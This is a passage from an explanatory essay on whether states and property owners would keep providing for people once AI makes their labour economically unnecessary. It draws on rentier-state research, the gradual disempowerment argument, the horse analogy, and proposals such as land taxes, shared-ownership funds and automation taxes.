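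The last row shows the school spending that produces the most output. This spending makes the country slightly richer than having no schools, but owners lose 0.18 while workers gain 0.20, so owners would vote against the schools and workers would vote for them. If owners control the government, it may close schools whose benefits would have exceeded their cost.

Galor and Moav anticipate this conflict in a footnote. In their model, the rich and poor agree on school taxes only because each group receives a fixed share of output. If capital and skill were easier to substitute for each other than the model assumes, the poor would want higher school taxes than the rich would, and if they were harder to substitute, the rich would want the higher taxes. So where AI still needs skilled people to work with it, its owners could come to strongly support public education.

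Carvalho presents the worst case as an extreme possibility, not a forecast. If production and military power no longer depended on the size of a country's population, economic and political elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. They would also have no material reason to support a universal basic income for people who had lost their jobs.

### Living on AI income as other states live on oil

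In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare advanced AI to oil because both can bring in large incomes for a few companies and governments without much work from the population. A state that lives mainly on such income is called a rentier state.

Drago and Laine argue that governments have two selfish reasons to look after people. Productive people pay more tax, and unhappy people can vote out or overthrow their rulers. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine expect that share to rise as AI companies earn more and workers earn less. They suggest watching for budgets that start to look like Norway's, where oil provides about 30% of state revenue, or Saudi Arabia's, where it provides 75%.

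They argue that jobs such as teaching will not necessarily always go to humans. Parents may well prefer a human teacher, but a government would no longer earn anything by paying for one, and parents without work could not pay either.

A government that wants more revenue has no reason to close its schools just because it has oil income. Suppose a school place costs $50,000 and raises a child's lifetime earnings by $200,000 in today's money. If the government collects 30% of that increase in tax, it gets $60,000 back and comes out $10,000 ahead, however much it also earns from oil.

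AI could eliminate the government's financial return on schooling. If machines can do much of what a child learns to do, schooling might raise lifetime earnings by only $100,000. The government would then get back $30,000 and lose $20,000 on each place. Oil doesn't replace skilled workers, so in this respect AI could weaken the case for schooling more than oil did.

Drago and Laine give other reasons to expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states still need people to run their armies and ministries, and they have to prepare for the oil to run out. Saudi Arabia, for instance, is trying to build up other industries. A government with capable AI might not need officials or another source of income.

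### Whether oil money makes governments neglect people

The comparison is useful only if oil had the effect that Drago and Laine describe. They report that nearly three-quarters of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, although the country has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion. But most of that wealth is still in the ground, so the government has never received it. Decades of war are also a more direct explanation for the poverty.

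Comparisons between countries can mislead in a similar way. Many oil states have authoritarian governments, but some were authoritarian before they found oil. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by following each country over time. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to depend more on oil and minerals, and that their transitions to democracy were no less complete. The *American Political Science Review* published a later version in 2011.

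Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined that analysis, which uses data going back to 1800. They argue that oil began to hold back democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and started to keep the profits. If so, averaging over two centuries hides the effect. For AI, this suggests that the harm depends on who receives the income. A country whose AI profits go to foreign shareholders would face different political problems from one whose government collects them.

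Haber and Menaldo's findings are about democracy, but an undemocratic government can still build clinics. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of people's health in Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person per year.

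States with similar resource incomes can treat their populations very differently. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while public services expanded quickly. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and a small group around the president kept most of the resource income. Two countries can't establish a general rule, and these two differed in many other ways.

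Eibl and Hertog expect an oil-rich ruler to keep the oil revenue unless neglecting people would endanger the regime. Schools and clinics bring smaller returns in an economy built on oil, and educated citizens may demand political change. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies shared the wealth because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

### Norway and the Gulf

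Norway shares its oil wealth widely without any threat of revolt. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each resident. Drago and Laine credit the country's institutions, since Norway was already a stable democracy with capable officials and little corruption when it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

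Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well, but its example is only partly reassuring because its government still needs people to work. If about 30% of state revenue comes from oil, much of the other 70% depends on Norwegians having jobs. Norway has never had to decide what to spend on a population that produces almost nothing.

The richest Gulf states come closer to that situation. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, much of the economy could run without citizens' labor, since foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents and do almost all the work in private companies. Citizens receive free schooling and health care, and many have well-paid government jobs that exist partly to share out the oil money.

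The migrants who build the roads and clean the offices get far less. Under the kafala sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay has traditionally depended on one employer, who could often stop them from changing jobs. Both countries have loosened these rules, but migrants still cannot expect most of the benefits citizens receive.

Governments treated the citizens better than the migrants because citizens' loyalty keeps the ruling families in power. If governments looked after people mainly because they needed their work, the migrants would have been the better treated group. As with convict leasing, employers needed the labor but could easily replace any particular worker, in this case by recruiting from much poorer countries. Migrants who protest can also lose their right to stay.

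The citizens' lives show that a state can spend generously for decades on people whose work it hardly needs, which is evidence against the strongest version of Drago and Laine's argument. But these groups are small and share very large incomes. Paying for a few hundred thousand citizens is much easier than paying for a country of 100 million, unless AI income is correspondingly larger.

### What makes a ruler spend on people whose work it does not need

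For a ruler who cares only about staying in power, schools and clinics are worth paying for when

$$\Delta p \cdot V > C$$

*C* is what they cost each year, *V* is what staying in power is worth to the ruler, and Δ*p* is how much the spending lowers the yearly chance of losing power.

Suppose a ruler values staying in power at $50 billion, and spending $2 billion a year on clinics cuts the risk of a successful revolt from 10% to 5%. That reduction is worth $2.5 billion to the ruler, so the spending continues. Now suppose AI surveillance and armed drones cut the risk to 2% without the clinics. Even if the clinics removed all of the remaining risk, they would be worth only $1 billion to the ruler, who would save money by closing them.

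Drago and Laine expect something like this, so they don't think the threat of revolt will protect people for long. They draw on *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), which warns that AI could push societies toward a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses surveillance to control its people. The paper also describes the opposite danger, a state that loses legitimacy and becomes too weak to govern. Such a state might be unable to provide schools and hospitals even if its leaders wanted to.

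AI could also give a ruler more to lose. If AI income raised the value of power from $50 billion to $150 billion, removing the last 2% risk of losing power would be worth $3 billion, and a ruler would again have reason to pay for $2 billion of schools and clinics. The decision would depend on whether additional surveillance could remove the same risk for less.

Even when the threat of revolt wins concessions, rulers can take them back once the threat fades. Drago and Laine raise this objection, and Acemoglu and Robinson think extending the vote solved the same problem in the 19th century. Oman's long fall in child deaths shows that concessions can last for decades, but nobody knows whether they would have lasted if the government had been certain it could put down any revolt.

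A democratic government makes a similar calculation about elections instead of revolts, but surveillance doesn't make it safe to ignore voters as long as elections remain fair. The order in which a country gets fair elections and new wealth may therefore matter a great deal. Norwegians could already vote out a government that wasted the oil money when that money arrived. People in Equatorial Guinea would have had to win that power from a ruler who could already pay his security forces without taxing the population.

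## What else protects people when production does not need them

A person whose work nobody needs might still own property, vote, have money to spend and know people who care about them, none of which requires a job today. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that all of these ultimately depend on people's labor, so they would weaken together without it. They distinguish explicit influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit influence people have because economies and states need their work and cooperation. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

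### Income from property

Shares, land and savings pay their owner whether or not the owner works. This is the main economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems do earn wages, companies can quickly build more computers, which could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

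So people as a group would probably stay rich, but many individuals might not. The poorer half of American households owns about 2.5% of household wealth. If all income came from wealth and everyone earned the same return, people in that half would get, on average, about 5% of the average income, or $4,500 a year if the average were $90,000. The economy would have to grow tenfold before the same property brought in $45,000. According to the notes, ownership would also be concentrated, with a few people holding much more economic power rather than AI systems holding all of it.

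Most families' property also started as wages. A worker saves for retirement out of pay, but a young person with no pay and no inheritance has nothing to save. When wages fall, property therefore protects people who already own it, and perhaps their children, much better than anyone else.

Owners can lose influence too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge (2025) on the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost influence to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats still lived very well. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Someone who owns the land under their home has some protection against that, and more than a tenant with the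 same wealth in a bank account.

Property rights also need courts and police to enforce them. Today, people who lose their savings to fraud or confiscation can often go back to work. If they could no longer earn wages, the same loss could leave them destitute, so they would depend much more on the state continuing to protect what they own.

### Votes and the law

People don't need a job to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies run by AI, called A-corps, and considers the objection that they would gradually take power from people. It answers that governments could tax A-corps and direct the money to people who had lost their jobs, while people kept the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

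That works as long as governments obey election results. If a government cancels an election, workers can strike, which reduces output and tax revenue. Officials can refuse to carry out orders, and soldiers can refuse to fire on crowds. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even ordinary tax collection relies on most people paying without being forced. All of this puts pressure on a government because it needs people. If AI systems ran the factories, the ministries and the drones, a general strike might do the government little harm.

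In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) traces this bargaining power to knowledge. Much of what a business needs to know has been in its employees' heads, where the business can't own it. An engineer who understands a factory can demand good pay and a say in decisions, because the business would lose that understanding if the engineer left. Once the knowledge is in software, the software's owner has that power instead. Brynjolfsson writes that a fully automated economy could still share its income widely, but that the recipients would be in a weak position if the people in control decided to stop sharing it.

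But strikes are only one reason governments leave office after losing an election. Rival politicians want their jobs, judges can rule against them, and many officials believe in the rules. None of these depends directly on what voters produce. A constitution could therefore outlast the economic conditions that helped create it, especially if the government's AI systems obeyed the law rather than the government's leader.

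Fair elections could still become less useful. Kulveit and colleagues worry that politicians will rely on AI to decide which laws to pass and how to write them, until neither voters nor politicians can understand the laws. According to the notes, this would do little harm if the AI is well aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want. They suggest giving everyone an AI system to represent their political interests. Such a system could explain a complicated law to a voter, but it wouldn't give a government that didn't need the voter any more reason to listen to them.

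### Spending power

Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so firms have a strong reason to make what people want, and a shop treats a pensioner's $50 the same as a worker's. But most customers get their money from work. If their wages disappear and nothing replaces them, they lose their influence as customers too.

Even people with money might find fewer firms willing to serve them. Suppose a data center will pay 30 cents for a unit of electricity and a greenhouse can afford only 10. The data center gets the electricity, and vegetables become scarcer until their price is high enough for growers to compete. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make some other things, such as entertainment, very cheap. Average prices could then fall, making people look better off even as they had trouble paying for groceries.

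### Concern for others

Parents feed babies who produce nothing, and many people give money to strangers. People can get this kind of help without being useful, but only from someone who has something to give.

If AI made an economy much richer, helping everyone would take less generosity than it does now. Guaranteeing each person $20,000 a year takes 22% of total income when average income is $90,000, but about 2% when it is $900,000. Even rather selfish owners might accept that. This assumes $20,000 still buys roughly what it does today, though it might buy less housing if land became scarce. Owners might also help only people they saw as their own, as the Gulf states do with their citizens.

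Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that concern for others would last. They argue that communities with beliefs that badly harmed their own members have tended to lose out to healthier communities, which limited how harmful a successful culture could be. If AI did the work and also spread the ideas, a society could grow powerful while its people did badly. According to the notes, this limit would disappear, but people would see who was flourishing and copy them, and people with money would keep paying for culture that was good for them. Such spending would protect only people who still have an income.

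### Pensions and disability benefits

Rich countries already spend heavily on people who produce little. Public pensions cost members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, about 8% of national output on average. Benefits for sickness and disability cost roughly another 2%. In the United States, Social Security paid about $1.5 trillion in 2024 to some 68 million people, most of them retired.

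Past work still greatly affects the benefits Americans receive. In January 2026 the average retired worker got $2,071 a month from Social Security, and the average disabled worker got $1,630. Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled even if they have never worked, paid a single person at most $994. That is about three-quarters of the official poverty line, though most recipients also get public health insurance.

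Social Security also depends on current workers, because payroll taxes provide about nine-tenths of its income. If wages shrank as a share of the economy, Congress would have to find the money elsewhere, even if the country had become rich enough to pay for pensions easily.

Retired people also have a lot of political power. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25. Younger voters have their own reasons to support pensions, since they have parents and expect to grow old.

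People born with severe intellectual disabilities are a better test, because they are few, they rarely vote, and most voters know they will never be in the same position. For a long time many of them were treated terribly. In the 1960s, Willowbrook, a New York state institution designed for about 4,000 people, held around 6,000 in filthy conditions. After a television exposé in 1972, families sued, and in 1975 the state agreed to improve conditions and move residents into smaller homes. The residents' lives improved because other people cared about them and could use the press and the courts, not because the residents had become more productive.

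So people don't have to be useful themselves to be well looked after, at least when they have allies with some power. But those allies were mostly workers and taxpayers, whom the state needed. If hardly anyone worked, far more voters would have a personal interest in generous benefits, which would help. However, the people paying for those benefits would be fewer and richer, and would need everyone else less.

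### The comparison with horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers facing automation to horses facing the tractor. The United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and about 26 million around 1915. By 1960 only about 3 million were left.

Technology increased demand for horses for decades before it replaced them. Railroads complemented horses by bringing more goods to each town, which horses then hauled from the station. Trucks and tractors were substitutes that did the horses' work. The railroad age would have been a poor guide to the future of horses, and the long rise in human wages is a similarly weak guide to what AI will do.

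Like the worker in the nutrition model, a horse couldn't keep its job by accepting less once a machine cost less than the horse's basic upkeep. Owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter. The population later partly recovered, mainly because people are fond of horses and enjoy riding and racing them. In 2023 there were about 6.7 million, roughly a quarter as many as farms and cities once supported.

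People have important advantages over the horses that tractors replaced. They can own the machines that replace their labor and profit from them. They can also vote, sue, fight back and decide whether to have children. But a person with no property, in a country without fair elections, has few of these advantages. The comparison with horses is therefore too pessimistic for people in general, but more worrying for the poorest.

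### Why the protections could fail together

Four protections are much safer than one if they fail independently, but a shared weakness removes much of that safety. To use invented numbers, suppose each protection has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together in only 1 in 625 cases. But if a single cause, such as the loss of people's economic value, has a 10% chance of bringing down all four, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 10.

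Kulveit and colleagues argue that power in one area can be used to gain power in another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies that gain from replacing people could do the same and weaken the laws that might have limited them.

Using one protection to make up for the failure of another can also put more strain on the first. Suppose wages collapse and the government replaces them with a monthly payment. People can eat, but they now depend on the government for their income, and it no longer needs their taxes. It could threaten to stop paying people who protest. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic problem has become a political one.

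The connections could also work in people's favor. Voters can pass laws that spread property more widely, and people with property can pay for newspapers, lawyers and campaigns that defend their right to vote. Since most rich democracies start with working elections and a lot of private wealth, it isn't obvious that a decline in one protection would weaken the others.

According to the notes, competition probably would not leave everyone powerless. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and the people running them would not want to lose control. They deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the others for breaking an agreement, and honest AI advisers could warn them of the danger. A gradual problem also leaves time to respond. The notes include a guess that if companies solve the technical problem of aligning AI, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than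 either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good argument that presidents and chief executives would be all right. It is much less comforting for everyone else, because the writer agrees that states would lose a reason to serve citizens whose labor had no value. If a few thousand people controlled everything, humanity would not count as disempowered, but a retired bus driver might be no better off than if it were.

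### Taxing land and windfalls

Korinek and Stiglitz treat redistribution as a replacement for insurance that nobody could buy. If people could have bought insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, they would have wanted a policy that paid out if AI cut wages. The winners would then compensate the losers under a contract they had freely signed. No such policy exists, partly because nobody can write a contract about a technology before someone has thought of it. Taxes and payments can instead compensate the losers afterward.

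Taxes reduce output least when they fall on things that people can't make less of, such as land. In the earlier example, machine labor and new capital raised landowners' income from about 33 to 84, while workers' total wages fell from about 33 to 21. A land tax of about 15% would raise enough to make up the workers' loss, and landowners would still have more than twice their original income. The amount of land would stay the same, so the tax would not reduce output. A 50% tax, if paid out to workers, would bring their income to about 63, nearly double what they had before the machines, and landowners would still have more than they started with.

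The same reasoning applies to some other gains. If AI makes existing buildings and equipment more valuable, a tax on that windfall can't discourage anybody from building them, because they already exist. But old capital is hard to tell from new, and taxing new capital would discourage investment. Governments could also tax innovators' profits beyond what they needed to make the effort worthwhile. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that Bill Gates would have worked much less if he had known the government would take half his earnings above $10 billion.

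Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest shorter patents, which would let competitors copy an invention and cut its price sooner. This would reduce the incentive to invent, so the best patent length balances that incentive against lower prices. Shorter patents might not help much where a company keeps its customers after the patent ends because everyone else uses its product.

These proposals show that a country could compensate everyone, but politics may prevent it. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that innovators could stop supporting public education once machines are smart enough, and could use their growing wealth to resist redistribution. Workers who expect this would be rational to oppose the technology, even if a fair division of the gains would make them better off.

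### Spreading ownership

Giving people property is one way to avoid an annual fight over taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz mention giving workers shares in companies, so that workers gain when shareholders do. They also suggest that the public should keep more of the returns from the research it funds, since the government supported much of the work behind AI.

Shares in an employer would leave out people who have no employer, but a fund that belongs to every resident would include them. Alaska has such a fund, built from oil revenue, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Residents don't have to work to receive the dividend, and its amount doesn't depend on their skills.

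The Alaskan dividend has proved less secure than private property. In 2016 the governor roughly halved it to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The state constitution stops politicians from spending the fund's principal, but it does not guarantee the dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. If people instead receive shares they can sell, they may lose the protection by selling them. Many Russians sold the vouchers they received in the privatizations of the early 1990s for very little, often because they needed cash.

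### A tax on automation

Some economists want to influence whether firms replace people, not just deal with the results. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model firms that all foresee that layoffs will lose them customers, yet lay people off anyway. They do so because a firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the saving in wages, while its competitors bear most of the sales lost when that worker spends less.

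In the model, *s* is what a firm saves by automating a task, and ℓ is the spending that the whole industry loses as a result. There are *N* equal firms, so each bears only ℓ/*N* of the loss. Tasks get harder to automate as a firm goes on, and *k* measures how quickly. Each firm automates a share of its tasks equal to

$$\frac{s - \ell/N}{k}$$

while the share that would give the firms the highest total profit is

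$$\frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

In one of the paper's illustrations, converted into dollars, a worker earns $100 a day for a task that AI can do for $30, so *s* is $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so ℓ is $35. With seven firms and *k* at $100, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for them jointly. Compared with no automation, each firm gains $1.63 a day per original job, instead of the $6.13 it would gain at 35%. Workers' income is also lower than it would be at 35%.

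| Policy | Share of tasks firms automate | Share that gives the highest total profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Firms give all profits to their workers | 61% | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 60% of their income | 67% | 50% |
| $30 tax on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises everyone's living standards and firms' sales. But the payment is the same whether or not a firm replaces somebody, so it doesn't change the firm's choice. A tax on profits doesn't change it either, since a firm that keeps 70% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. Firms can't solve the problem by agreeing to limit automation, because each would gain by breaking the agreement. The tax on automation works because it charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose when it replaces someone, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), or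 $30 here. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce ℓ and therefore the tax needed later.

The result depends on where the saved wages go. In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits on them, the gap shrinks. They think the problem would be worse in a model with many industries, because each industry's layoffs would hurt the others. But owners could also spend the money on chips and power plants, and then some industries would gain the sales that others lost.

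Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, a combination that standard models of competition would struggle to explain. US corporate profits were instead a record share of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement has not yet reached the scale at which the effect would show up, and they describe the trap as a weakness in the economy rather than a current crisis.

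### Restoring the employer's interest or replacing it

A tax on automation also affects the care employers provide, which the layoff model leaves out. The worker in the earlier example completes 10 + 4√*h* tasks a day when the employer spends *h* dollars on care, and won't take the job for less than $20. Suppose a machine can now do each task for $1.

| Policy | Job | Employer's spending on care |
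|---|---|---|
| None | no | nothing |
| Basic income of $20 a day | no | nothing |
| $6 a day to the employer for hiring the worker | yes | $4 |
| $1 tax on each task a machine does | yes | $16 |

The hiring subsidy saves the job, but an extra task is still worth only $1, so the employer has little reason to make the worker healthier. The tax raises the cost of using the machine to $2 a task, which doubles the value of the worker's output and quadruples the care the employer provides. But the employer then spends $36 on pay and care to get 26 tasks that machines could have done for $26 before tax. This waste grows as machines improve, because keeping the worker competitive takes an ever larger tax.

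Steering technology toward assisting workers could restore the employer's interest without that waste. Brynjolfsson argues that technology has mostly assisted workers. A builder with a bulldozer is worth far more to an employer than one with a shovel, and median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. He adds that if an inventor in ancient Greece had automated all the work of the time, people would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots but no modern medicine, because most of the value created since then came from new things.

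Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, managers and policymakers put too much effort into building machines that imitate people. A manager can easily test a machine that does an existing job, whereas inventing a new service means reorganizing the business. Korinek and Stiglitz propose taxing carbon and capital to encourage inventors to save energy and equipment instead of labor. Governments could also hire more people in education and health care and pay them better, which would push up wages elsewhere.

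Steering works only while people and AI can do valuable things better together. A tool that assists a programmer this year might do the whole job the next. In Restrepo's model, where computers can eventually do any work, a person's work is never worth more than the computing needed to replace it. Countries also compete, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that any limits on AI would give firms and governments a reason to get around them. Similarly, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that an automation tax could push work abroad unless countries coordinated or taxed imports to match.

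Basic income, public health care and dividends from shared property instead protect people whether or not employers have a reason to. They can reach children, carers and retired people, whom employers never had much reason to look after, and they pay for rest and comfort that add nothing to output. They also let a machine do the work when it is cheaper. Korinek and Stiglitz caution that subsidized jobs may be better than cash if people get meaning from work itself, though they also point out that most retired people seem to manage without it.

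The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to keep paying. An employer who neglects a productive worker loses money, but a government that cuts the benefits of people it doesn't need saves money. That is a reason to set up such programs early. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on tokens (the units of text that AI models process), argues that governments should pass one before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It bases part of its case on the false claim that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's spending on health is evidence against it. The case for acting early holds without that claim, because people can bargain for more while a strike still costs an employer money and a government still needs their taxes.

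A law passed early can still be repealed later, so its design also matters. A payment that legislators must approve every year is easy to cut. It is harder to cut a payment guaranteed by the constitution, or to take away property that people own in their own names, though both protections depend on the government obeying the courts. When Alaska's governor halved the dividend, residents still had their jobs, and they could take the state to court and vote for somebody else.
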